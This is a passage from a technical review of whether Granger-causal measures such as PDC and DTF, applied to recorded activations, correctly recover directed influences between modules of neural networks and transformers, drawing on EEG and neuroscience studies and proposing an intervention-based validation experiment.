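The link has the same strength in every row. Once the model includes s, only the noise in x can show whether y depends on x or directly on s. As that noise shrinks, ordinary PDC keeps its value but becomes hard to estimate, while generalised PDC falls towards zero. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) prove a related result for information measures. When two causes of a target depend on each other, the information that one provides beyond the other can understate its causal strength, and it approaches zero as the two become copies. Recording more signals to remove false links can therefore also hide real ones.

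The text is the extreme case, because it determines every activation while the network processes it. A VAR model without the text lacks the common cause of all the signals, but fully accounting for the text would leave no variation to analyse. Adding the token vectors to the VAR model is a compromise that removes only their linear effects over a limited number of lags. The remaining variation still comes from the text, but the VAR model treats it as separate noise in each module. If two modules respond to the same combination of words after different delays, the false link from the first example returns.

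### Blended signals

In EEG, signals from different brain sources blend almost instantly at each electrode. This is called volume conduction, and researchers have disagreed about whether it affects the DTF. In *Directed Transfer Function is not influenced by volume conduction*, Kamiński and Blinowska (2014) argued that the DTF between two channels is nonzero only if their waves are shifted relative to each other, and that volume conduction causes no such shift. To test this, they added the same 20 Hz wave to every channel of an EEG, which produced a peak in the channels' power but not in the DTF. They said that PDC has the same property and advised against trying to undo the blending before the analysis.

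In *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates*, Brunner, Billinger and colleagues (2016) objected that adding one wave equally to every channel poorly imitates the brain, where many sources reach each electrode at different strengths. They considered two sources, each of which depends only on its own previous values. If A is the diagonal matrix of the sources' coefficients and M is the matrix of mixing weights, the coefficient matrix for the channels is MAM⁻¹. When both channels contain both sources, the off-diagonal entries of this matrix are nonzero unless the two sources have the same coefficient.

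For example, suppose one source keeps 0.9 of its previous value and the other keeps 0.1. Each channel picks up its nearer source at full strength and the other at half strength. The coefficients between the channels are 0.53 in one direction and −0.53 in the other, although the sources never interact. The slow source is easier to predict than the fast one, and the forecaster needs both channels to work out how much of the current signal comes from each source.

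Van de Steen, Faes and colleagues (2016), in *Critical comments on EEG sensor space dynamical connectivity analysis*, also showed that the argument from shifts is wrong. They simulated two independent oscillators and blended them into channels with no shift between their waves, yet the DTF was clearly above zero in both directions. They explain that each source acts as a common driver of the channels, so the source's own memory appears in the model as influence between channels. Blending independent sources is harmless if the sources have no memory. It is also harmless if they all have the same pattern of memory, the recording has no measurement noise, and there are no more channels than sources.

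Kamiński and Blinowska (2017), in *The Influence of Volume Conduction on DTF Estimate and the Problem of Its Mitigation*, conceded that blending affects the DTF but considered the effect secondary. They noted that a source's field fades with distance, and that DTF results from the scalp agree with what is known about brain activity during finger movements. They also cited a simulation by Brunner and colleagues in which one of three sources drives another. The DTF for that link was 0.72 between the nearest channels, while the false links ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. Kamiński and Blinowska describe the false links as almost ten times weaker, but this is true only of the weakest, and the strongest is about a quarter of the real link. A threshold would remove the false links in that simulation, but it could also discard weak real links.

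Each coordinate of a transformer's residual stream is also a blend, because it sums contributions from many modules. The defence based on distance does not apply here, because whatever layer 2 adds stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that correlations last longer in deeper layers, so the harmless cases are also unlikely. PDC between two coordinates could therefore be large even if the modules that write to them never influence each other.

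But blending is much easier to undo in a transformer, because each module's output is available before the network adds it to the stream. EEG researchers have to estimate the sources from the electrodes with a model of the head, and many sets of sources fit the same recording. In another simulation, Van de Steen and colleagues estimated the sources successfully. The only real link had a Granger causality of 0.41, compared with 0.50 when measured from the original sources, and no false link exceeded 0.004. Kamiński and Blinowska replied that the simulation used the same head model to create the blend and to undo it, which is impossible with a real head.

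Recording these outputs separately keeps the modules' signals from blending, but it does not separate different kinds of information within one module's output or remove the common input from the text. The engineer also has the advantage of reading activations without measurement noise. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* reports that, in a simulated chain of five signals with 500 samples, Granger tests found every real link without such noise but only 38 per cent at the highest noise level.

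### Exact copies

The lack of noise becomes a disadvantage when one signal exactly determines another. Suppose that y(n) = 0.8x(n−1) with no noise at all. The following equations then give the same values for z:

z(n) = 0.5y(n−1) + w(n)

z(n) = 0.4x(n−2) + w(n)

In the first, z depends directly on y. In the second, z depends directly on x, and y has no effect on z. No recording can show which is right, because y(n−1) always equals 0.8x(n−2).

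Software may still return an answer, but the resulting map depends on the analyst's settings rather than on the system. A model of order 1 excludes x(n−2), so it gives a coefficient of 0.5 from y to z and none from x. With order 2, analysts commonly choose the equally good solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This gives 0.20 from y and 0.24 from x, which matches neither equation.

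An attention head that always attends to the previous token could create this situation, since it computes a fixed linear function of that token's vector (ignoring the rescaling that transformers apply before each layer). A later head might read either the copy or the original two tokens back, and the recording would be the same for both circuits.

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data call this a failure of faithfulness, the assumption that every statistical independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, illustrate it with a chain in which X determines Y exactly and Y influences Z. Z is then independent of Y given X, and also independent of X given Y. The PC algorithm, a standard method, removes the link between two variables whenever it finds such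 an independence, so it leaves Z unconnected to both X and Y.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that when some variables exactly determine others, generally no causal graph matches all the independences in the data. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about circuits, applies this to neural networks, where each layer determines every neuron in the next. A related problem affects modules recorded as vectors. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) warns that faithfulness can fail among a vector's components if some are nearly indistinguishable.

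These problems limit only what an analyst can infer from activations. An engineer can still read the network's real structure from the code and weights.

Exact copying can also hide a strong influence. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example by Ay and Polani in which two binary signals copy each other at every step. Each signal's value from two steps ago perfectly predicts its present value, so the other signal adds nothing to the prediction and the transfer entropy is zero. The table shows the results when some copies contain errors. Janzing and colleagues' own measure of causal strength is based on the effect of cutting the link.

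| Share of copies with an error | Transfer entropy (bits) | Causal strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1 per cent | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

As the copying becomes more reliable, causal strength rises but transfer entropy falls. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) describes the same problem in brain recordings. If a source responds in nearly the same way every time an event occurs, transfer entropy can be close to zero even when the source has a large effect on its target. Barnett and colleagues say that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

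### Adding randomness

More varied text can help the model distinguish near-copies, such as two heads that behave almost identically on news articles but differently on computer code. But it cannot separate exact copies, because y equals 0.8x(n−1) whatever the input. It also doesn't remove the common input.

Random sampling of tokens during generation has similar limits. Each random choice enters at the first layer and reaches every module, so it acts as another common input. Sampling does help an analyst study feedback from the last layer to the first. Because the same probabilities can lead to different tokens, the analyst can separate the effect of the chosen token from the effect of the activity that preceded it.

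Engineers can also leave dropout on while they record. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network, normally during training. If it affects x and y independently, y is no longer an exact copy of x. However, a model trained without dropout has never had to work with parts disabled.

The most direct method is to add independent noise to a module's output. Suppose the engineer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to y, and w has variance 1. With 10,000 tokens, the standard error of the coefficient from y to z is 0.1. If z depends on y, the coefficient of 0.5 is five standard errors above zero. If z depends only on x, the estimate will be close to zero.

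To separate the effect of x on y from common input, the analyst has to record the noise added to x and test whether y responds to it. In the first example y does not respond, so the estimated effect is zero apart from sampling error. Calculating PDC in the usual way after adding the noise still gives a false coefficient, because x still contains s. Noise with a variance of 1.25 only halves that coefficient, from 0.8 to 0.4.

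He and Toyoizumi (2023), in *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing*, used this approach on OPT-125m, a language model with 12 layers. They perturbed a lower layer with random noise and measured the change in a higher one. They reduced each layer to 20 dimensions and calculated, for each delay τ:

C(τ) = dYᵀ dX(τ) / (T − τ)

Here dX(τ) is the noise in the lower layer, shifted by τ tokens, dY is the resulting change in the higher layer, and T is the number of tokens. The text is the same with and without the noise, so the text, as a common input, cannot create a false link. He and Toyoizumi then summed the effect sizes over all delays and counted every value above the median as a link. This rule always counts half of the pairs as links, so their graph ranks connections but does not test whether each one exists.

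An analyst could instead keep the delays separate. If the noise is small and drawn independently at each token, dividing C(τ) by the noise variance estimates the average response after τ tokens. The Fourier transform of these responses gives entries of the transfer function H(f), which can be used to compute the DTF. The result would describe how a disturbance affects the network, including its indirect effects.

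Adding noise is an intervention, so it is impossible with stored activations alone. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) also relies on interventions to recover links between signals that share hidden sources. In its model, the recorded signals do not affect the hidden ones. This holds if the hidden source is a text that the network only reads, but not if it is an unrecorded module that receives input from recorded ones.

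The engineer also has to choose how much noise to add. Halving its standard deviation quadruples the number of tokens the analyst needs for the same precision, but a lot of noise can push later layers outside their normal range, as zero ablation does.

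## Comparisons with known wiring and with interventions

In a simulated network, researchers can compare a map of connections inferred from recordings with the network's actual connections. Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024) did this in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, using a model of a brain circuit that chooses between left and right. Two sensorimotor units compete to make the choice, and two motor units carry it out. Another unit supplies inhibition, and a sixth tracks uncertainty.

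Asadpour and Wong-Lin ran 2,000 trials at each level of difficulty, set by the difference between the left and right inputs. They used conditional Granger causality, which accounts for the other units' pasts. A value of 0.5 means that the source's past removes 39 per cent of the remaining error variance. They fitted separate models to short time windows because activity changes quickly during a decision. They also analysed correct choices and errors separately.

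Some links appeared in 100-millisecond windows on the hardest trials, where the inputs differed by less than 4 per cent, but not in longer windows or on easier trials. The maps also differed between correct choices and errors. Around the moment of decision, for example, a link from the right sensorimotor unit to the left one appeared only for correct choices, and a link from the inhibitory unit to the left sensorimotor unit appeared only for errors. Asadpour and Wong-Lin recovered most of the model's connections by merging the maps, though they give no count. The merged map missed some real connections and included false ones.

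Most of the false links matched indirect routes through other units. Conditional Granger causality should remove such links if the model includes the unit in between, but Asadpour and Wong-Lin left inactive units out of the analysis. They also averaged the signals over 50 milliseconds and sampled them every 5 milliseconds, so any faster influence fell within a single time step. Either choice could make an indirect influence look direct. Merging the maps added to the false links, because a false link in any one map also appears in the merged map.

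Asadpour and Wong-Lin attribute the missing connections to low activity. A silent unit keeps its outgoing connections, but they carry no varying signal, so a map of influence during those trials could be right to leave them out, even though the omission would be an error in a map of wiring.

The abstract describes the network as trained, but the methods section reports only simulations of a model published in 2019 and no training step. The test was therefore of a simulated brain circuit, and its success may not carry over to networks whose weights come from training. Asadpour and Wong-Lin did not try PDC, although they cite earlier work that found Granger causality more sensitive and more specific.

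### Rhythm and strong feedback

Granger causality can succeed or fail on the same circuit depending on the circuit's activity. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss a test by Kispersky and colleagues on a model of the pyloric network, a small circuit that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. Granger causality correctly identified a known connection between two types of neuron when the activity was irregular, but failed when it was rhythmic, as it is in the natural circuit. Srinivasan and Stevens attribute this failure to the mechanisms that keep the circuit working when its properties change.

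Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues (2008) were more optimistic. In *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks*, they combined three Granger-based methods and concluded that together these quickly give a relatively complete picture of a network's causal structure.

Strong feedback causes a more general problem. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied networks whose units are highly correlated because they strongly influence one another. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), the inferred connections are biased however long the recording is, even if it includes every neuron. The usual error is finding connections that do not exist. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium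 sampling* (2020) attributes this error to a mismatch between the fitted model and the real dynamics, which the researchers consider inevitable in practice.

Three signals are enough to show how a mismatch creates a false link. Suppose that x takes a fresh Gaussian value with variance 1 at every step and drives both of the others:

y(n) = |x(n−1)| + u(n)

z(n) = ReLU(x(n−2)) + w(n)

The noise u has variance 0.1, and y has no influence on z. But ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and a linear model can capture the |x|/2 term only through y. With unlimited data, a VAR model of order 2 gives a coefficient of 0.5 from x to z and 0.39 from y to z. The false link from y to z would disappear if the model accounted for the ReLU.

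Das and Fiete's remedy is to push the network far from its usual activity with a simple suppressive input, then analyze recordings made just afterward. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) quotes the researchers as saying this is better than applying sophisticated algorithms to ordinary recordings. An engineer could easily do the same in a trained recurrent network by pushing its activations down and letting them recover. But this requires intervening on the network, so it would not help an auditor who has only stored activations.

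### Lesions in evolved networks and a microprocessor

Networks shaped by optimisation are closer to trained ones. In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, Seth (2005) used networks optimised to keep a simulated head and eye fixed on a target. He graphed the Granger-causal links among each network's units and looked for "causal sources", which influence the rest of the network more than it influences them, and "causal sinks", which do the opposite.

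Networks with rich adaptive behaviour had denser causal links than those with simple behaviour, and a stronger flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs. Seth also reports that the analysis could predict how lesions would affect a network's function. This is encouraging because the prediction came from undisturbed activity and the test was an intervention. A correct prediction shows that the analysis captured what the damaged part contributes to behaviour, but not that each causal link it inferred into or out of that part is right.

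Lesions can also mislead about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The chip's wiring and function are fully understood, and it is deterministic, like a transformer processing a given text. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games.

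Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors". These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only some of the games need.

Jonas and Kording also tried other methods, including estimating connections from activity. Overall, the analyses revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information. They recommend testing methods on such engineered systems before trusting them on brains. A trained network is a less convenient test system than a chip because, although its wiring is known, nobody has a complete account of what its parts do.

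### Predicting the effect of pruning

*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* makes the most direct comparison of an observational score with interventions on individual connections. Venkatesh and colleagues trained small feedforward networks on classification tasks, such as separating people with high and low incomes in the 1994 US census. The training data were skewed so that the networks also picked up a bias related to a protected attribute, which was sex in the census task. The researchers measured how much information each part of a network carried about the correct answer and about the protected attribute. They then pruned one connection at a time, setting its weight to zero, and measured the change in the network's accuracy and bias.

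Their score for a node V is the largest amount of information that its activation adds about a message M, over all choices of other nodes in the same layer:

flow through V = max I(M; V | S)

Here S is the chosen set of other nodes. Taking the maximum credits a node with information that appears only in combination with others. The score for a connection is the flow through its source multiplied by the size of the connection's weight.

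Each row of the table shows the correlation between this score and the change after pruning, pooled over 100 networks. A negative correlation means that removing connections with more flow caused larger drops, as the researchers expected.

| Network | Accuracy, first layer measured | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, first layer measured | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 1 hidden layer | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
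| Census, 1 hidden layer | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Census, 2 hidden layers | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 hidden layers | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

The strongest correlation, −0.77, means the score explained 59 per cent of the variation in the effects of pruning. In the digit network, no layer had a correlation stronger than −0.19, so the score explained less than 4 per cent. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection from a larger network seldom changes the output much. This is discouraging for language models, although even the digit network had only six units in each hidden layer.

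Using the scores to choose groups of parts worked better. In the networks trained on artificial data, the researchers gradually weakened the parts that carried the most information about the protected attribute relative to information about the correct answer. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 2. In one of the census networks, this approach also gave a better trade-off than choosing parts at random. Weakening whole nodes generally worked better than weakening the same number of individually chosen connections.

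The test provides weaker evidence about recordings than the correlations suggest. Every connection leaving a node carries the same activation, so the scores of those connections differ only because of their weights. The recorded activity supplies only a score for each node. Finding out how much it adds would require knowing how well the weights alone predict the effects of pruning. The researchers also measured those effects at the network's output rather than at the node the connection leads to.

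Two counterexamples show why the scores can fail even with perfect data. In the first, mentioned earlier, a node has information about M but never passes it on. In the second, a node carries no information about M but controls whether M reaches the output. Removing this second node changes how the output depends on M, although no information about M flows through it.

Venkatesh and colleagues also tried a faster estimate based only on correlations, which is closer to what a linear VAR model can detect. It took under two minutes, whereas the estimate based on nonlinear classifiers was part of a run of more than 11 hours. On the census data, where the main estimate used linear classifiers, the fast estimate gave similar trade-offs. On the artificial data, where a curved boundary separates the two classes, it gave erratic results. They attribute this to nearly redundant signals, which make the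 matrix calculations unstable, and to the nonlinear relationship itself. Both problems would also affect PDC in a transformer.

### Attention heads grouped by correlation

For transformers, Li and colleagues made the closest comparison between recordings and a circuit found through interventions. Earlier researchers had used activation patching to find 26 heads in GPT-2 small that complete the sentence about Mary and John, and sorted them into seven classes by role. Li and colleagues tested whether the correlations they recorded on ordinary text would reproduce those classes.

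They first used an algorithm to divide all 144 heads into communities whose members are more strongly correlated than expected. They then compared the communities, C, with the published classes, Y, using normalised mutual information:

NMI = 2 I(C; Y) / (H(C) + H(Y))

H measures how varied a set of labels is, in bits. The score is 1 if the two groupings are identical and 0 if they are independent. Li and colleagues calculated the score only for the 26 heads with a known class.

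The score was 0.41 with plain correlations and 0.37 after Li and colleagues adjusted for the size of the residual stream. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights scored 0.05. The right baseline for chance is instead the score with shuffled class labels, because dividing 26 heads into several groups produces some agreement by accident. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels and kept the communities, the score averaged about 0.17. Scores as high as the real ones would arise by chance with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.002, respectively.

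A second score, purity, is the share of heads that belong to the main community for their class. It was 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.70 for random weights and about 0.66 for shuffled labels. Purity is easy to inflate, since a single community containing every head would score 1.

These results show that heads with similar roles tend to be active on the same tokens. That could help a researcher who has found one head in a circuit decide which others to examine. But the correlations have no direction, and heads with the same role may respond to the same input without influencing one another.

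In another test, Li and colleagues compared correlations between attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, where groups of four heads share the weights that determine what they can read from each token. The mean absolute correlation was 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in different groups of the same layer. The recordings thus recovered a known part of the architecture. But heads in the same layer cannot influence each other, so the test detected shared weights and shared input.

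Li and colleagues also compared the recorded correlations between heads with the weights that link heads in different layers. For each pair, they multiplied the matrix for what the earlier head writes by the matrices for what the later head reads and passes on. The size of these products indicates how strongly the earlier head could affect the later one. Across all such pairs in GPT-2 small, the correlation between this size and the recorded correlations, after adjustment for the residual stream, was −0.03. Within the middle and late thirds of the network it was 0.20, which leaves 96 per cent of the variation unexplained.

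The pattern differed in other models. Pythia-160M had an overall value of 0.00, with 0.40 in its early layers and −0.07 in its late ones, and Llama 3.1 8B had an overall value of 0.075. Correlation is therefore a poor guide to which heads have strong pathways between them. It may still be a good guide to influence, because the weights determine only what a pathway could carry, and a strong pathway may go unused on a given text. Patching the same pairs would show whether correlation or the weights better match the network's behaviour.

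### Heads ranked by time-lagged information

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did intervene on the models they recorded. Their time-lagged scores, described earlier, separate synergy, the information two heads provide only together, from redundancy, the information they share. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners, ranked the heads on synergy and on redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. The most synergistic heads were mainly in the middle layers.

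They then removed heads one by one, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. To stop early differences from accumulating, they gave the damaged model the text that the intact model had written. Predictions changed more than when they removed heads in random order. In a second test, they added noise to a quarter of the heads and gave the model maths problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic quarter and least when it affected the most redundant quarter.

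Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, gave a similar result. When the researchers updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, updating the synergistic half improved the model more than updating the redundant half or a random half. The choice of half made no significant difference in supervised training on worked solutions.

Zhang and colleagues found the same order of importance with similar scores. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed heads starting from the synergistic end of the ranking, moderately when they removed heads at random, and least when they started from the redundant end. They report the same trend in four other models from the Qwen and Llama families.

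The two groups' results are good evidence that the rankings help identify which heads matter, but they do not establish that synergy is the reason. The high-ranking heads cluster in the middle layers, so a ranking based on depth alone might also beat a random order. Choosing the random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations. The tests also did not examine whether any particular pair of heads interacts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that the ranking reflects how many synergistic pairs a head belongs to, not the full set of interactions among larger groups.

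### Why important nodes do not validate arrows

A ranking of heads discards most of the information in a map. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and averaging each head's scores over its partners leaves 144 numbers. Many different maps produce the same 144 numbers, so an ablation that confirms the ranking does not show which map is right.

Suppose a network has four modules and only two links, A→C and B→D, but an analyst's map shows A→D and B→C. The map correctly identifies A and B as sources and C and D as targets. If the output depends on C and D, removing A or B will change it, as expected from the map. Every test on single modules would support the map, although both of its arrows are wrong. If the scores had no direction, as in the work on synergy, even a map with sources and targets swapped could pass these tests.

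To test the arrow from A to D, a researcher has to change A and measure its direct effect on D for PDC, or its total effect on D for the DTF. Pairs without an arrow, such as A and C, need the same test.

Zhang and colleagues carried out most of such a test for whole layers. They subtracted what layer s had added to the residual stream from the input of a later layer l, recalculated only layer l, and measured the relative change in what it wrote:

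D(s, l) = ‖Δₗ − Δ̄ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

Here Δₗ is layer l's normal contribution to the residual stream, Δ̄ₗ is its contribution after the intervention, and the double bars denote a vector's length. This gives a direct effect for every ordered pair of layers. Zhang and colleagues used these effects to show that later layers depend heavily on the middle ones. The same effects could be used to check a directed map of influence between layers, but Zhang and colleagues' time-lagged scores are undirected and so don't provide such a map.

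### The missing experiment

The table shows what each of the main tests compared.

| Test | Network | Measure | Standard | Checks individual directed links? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadpour and Wong-Lin | Simulated decision circuit | Conditional Granger causality | Known wiring | Yes |
| Das and Fiete | Strongly recurrent networks | Connections inferred from activity | Known wiring | Yes |
| Seth | Evolved controllers | Granger causality | Lesions | No |
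| *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* | Trained classifiers | Information flow times weight | Pruning | Partly, through the output |
| Li and colleagues | Trained transformers | Correlation | Classes from patching, and weights | No |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Trained transformers | Time-lagged information | Ablation of heads | No |

These comparisons support using statistical scores from recordings for limited purposes, such as identifying parts of a trained network that matter more than average and grouping parts with similar roles. Evidence about individual directed links comes mainly from simulated brain circuits, where Granger causality recovered many real links but also produced false ones. Nobody appears to have tested PDC or the DTF link by link against interventions on a trained network.

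A recurrent network would be the best place to start, because its time steps suit both measures. Torre and colleagues' networks have 150 units, which form 22,350 ordered pairs. In a fully connected network, almost every pair has some connection, so there would be few absent links for testing false positives. Blocking, say, 90 per cent of the connections before training would solve this by leaving 2,235 real links and 20,115 absent ones.

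The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Run the trained network on varied inputs, record every unit, and calculate PDC and the DTF. A model of order 1 has 150 coefficients per equation, so 15,000 steps would provide 100 samples for each.
2. Pick a step, replace one unit's activation with a value from elsewhere in the recording, and keep all the others as they were. The change in every unit at the next step gives the direct effects. One run tests a source against all its possible targets, so 150 runs cover every pair at that step.
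3. Repeat this at many steps. For each pair, the slope of the target's response against the size of the change gives an intervention-based coefficient. Putting these coefficients into the formula for PDC produces values on the same scale as the fitted ones.
4. Let each change spread through the network while the input stays the same, and record the later steps as well. The Fourier transform of the average responses gives the transfer function, from which the engineer can calculate an intervention-based DTF.

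The third step matters because PDC depends on a source's other targets, so it could disagree with raw effect sizes even if the fitted model were perfect. The engineer should also record the average absolute size of each response. Otherwise, a link whose positive and negative effects cancel would count as absent in both the recording and the intervention, and the test would not reveal one of PDC's known weaknesses.

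The DTF should be checked against effect sizes from interventions rather than against the wiring. Each unit has about 15 outgoing connections, so almost every unit can reach every other within three steps, and nearly any influence the DTF reported would count as correct.

Changing one unit at a time may also miss some influence. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, a seminar abstract from ICNS Hamburg, criticises the standard practice of manipulating one node and tracking another. Changing some units in pairs would show how often one compensates for the other.

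A single accuracy figure would be misleading. A map with no arrows would classify 90 per cent of the pairs in this network correctly, because 90 per cent have no link. Suppose PDC finds 80 per cent of the real links and also reports links for 5 per cent of the unlinked pairs. It then classifies about 93 per cent of all pairs correctly, but 1,006 of its 2,794 arrows are false. The engineer should report both the share of real links found and the share of arrows that are correct.

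The results also need simple baselines, such as lagged correlation, the variance of the source, and the size of the connecting weight. If lagged correlation ranked the links as well as PDC does, there would be little reason to fit a VAR model. Running the same test on the untrained network would show whether the measures work only on the kind of activity that training produces.

The engineer could then make the test harder by leaving the input or some units out of the recording, and count the false arrows that appear. The equivalent test in GPT-2 small would compare the extended VAR model's arrows with path patching results for a sample of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.
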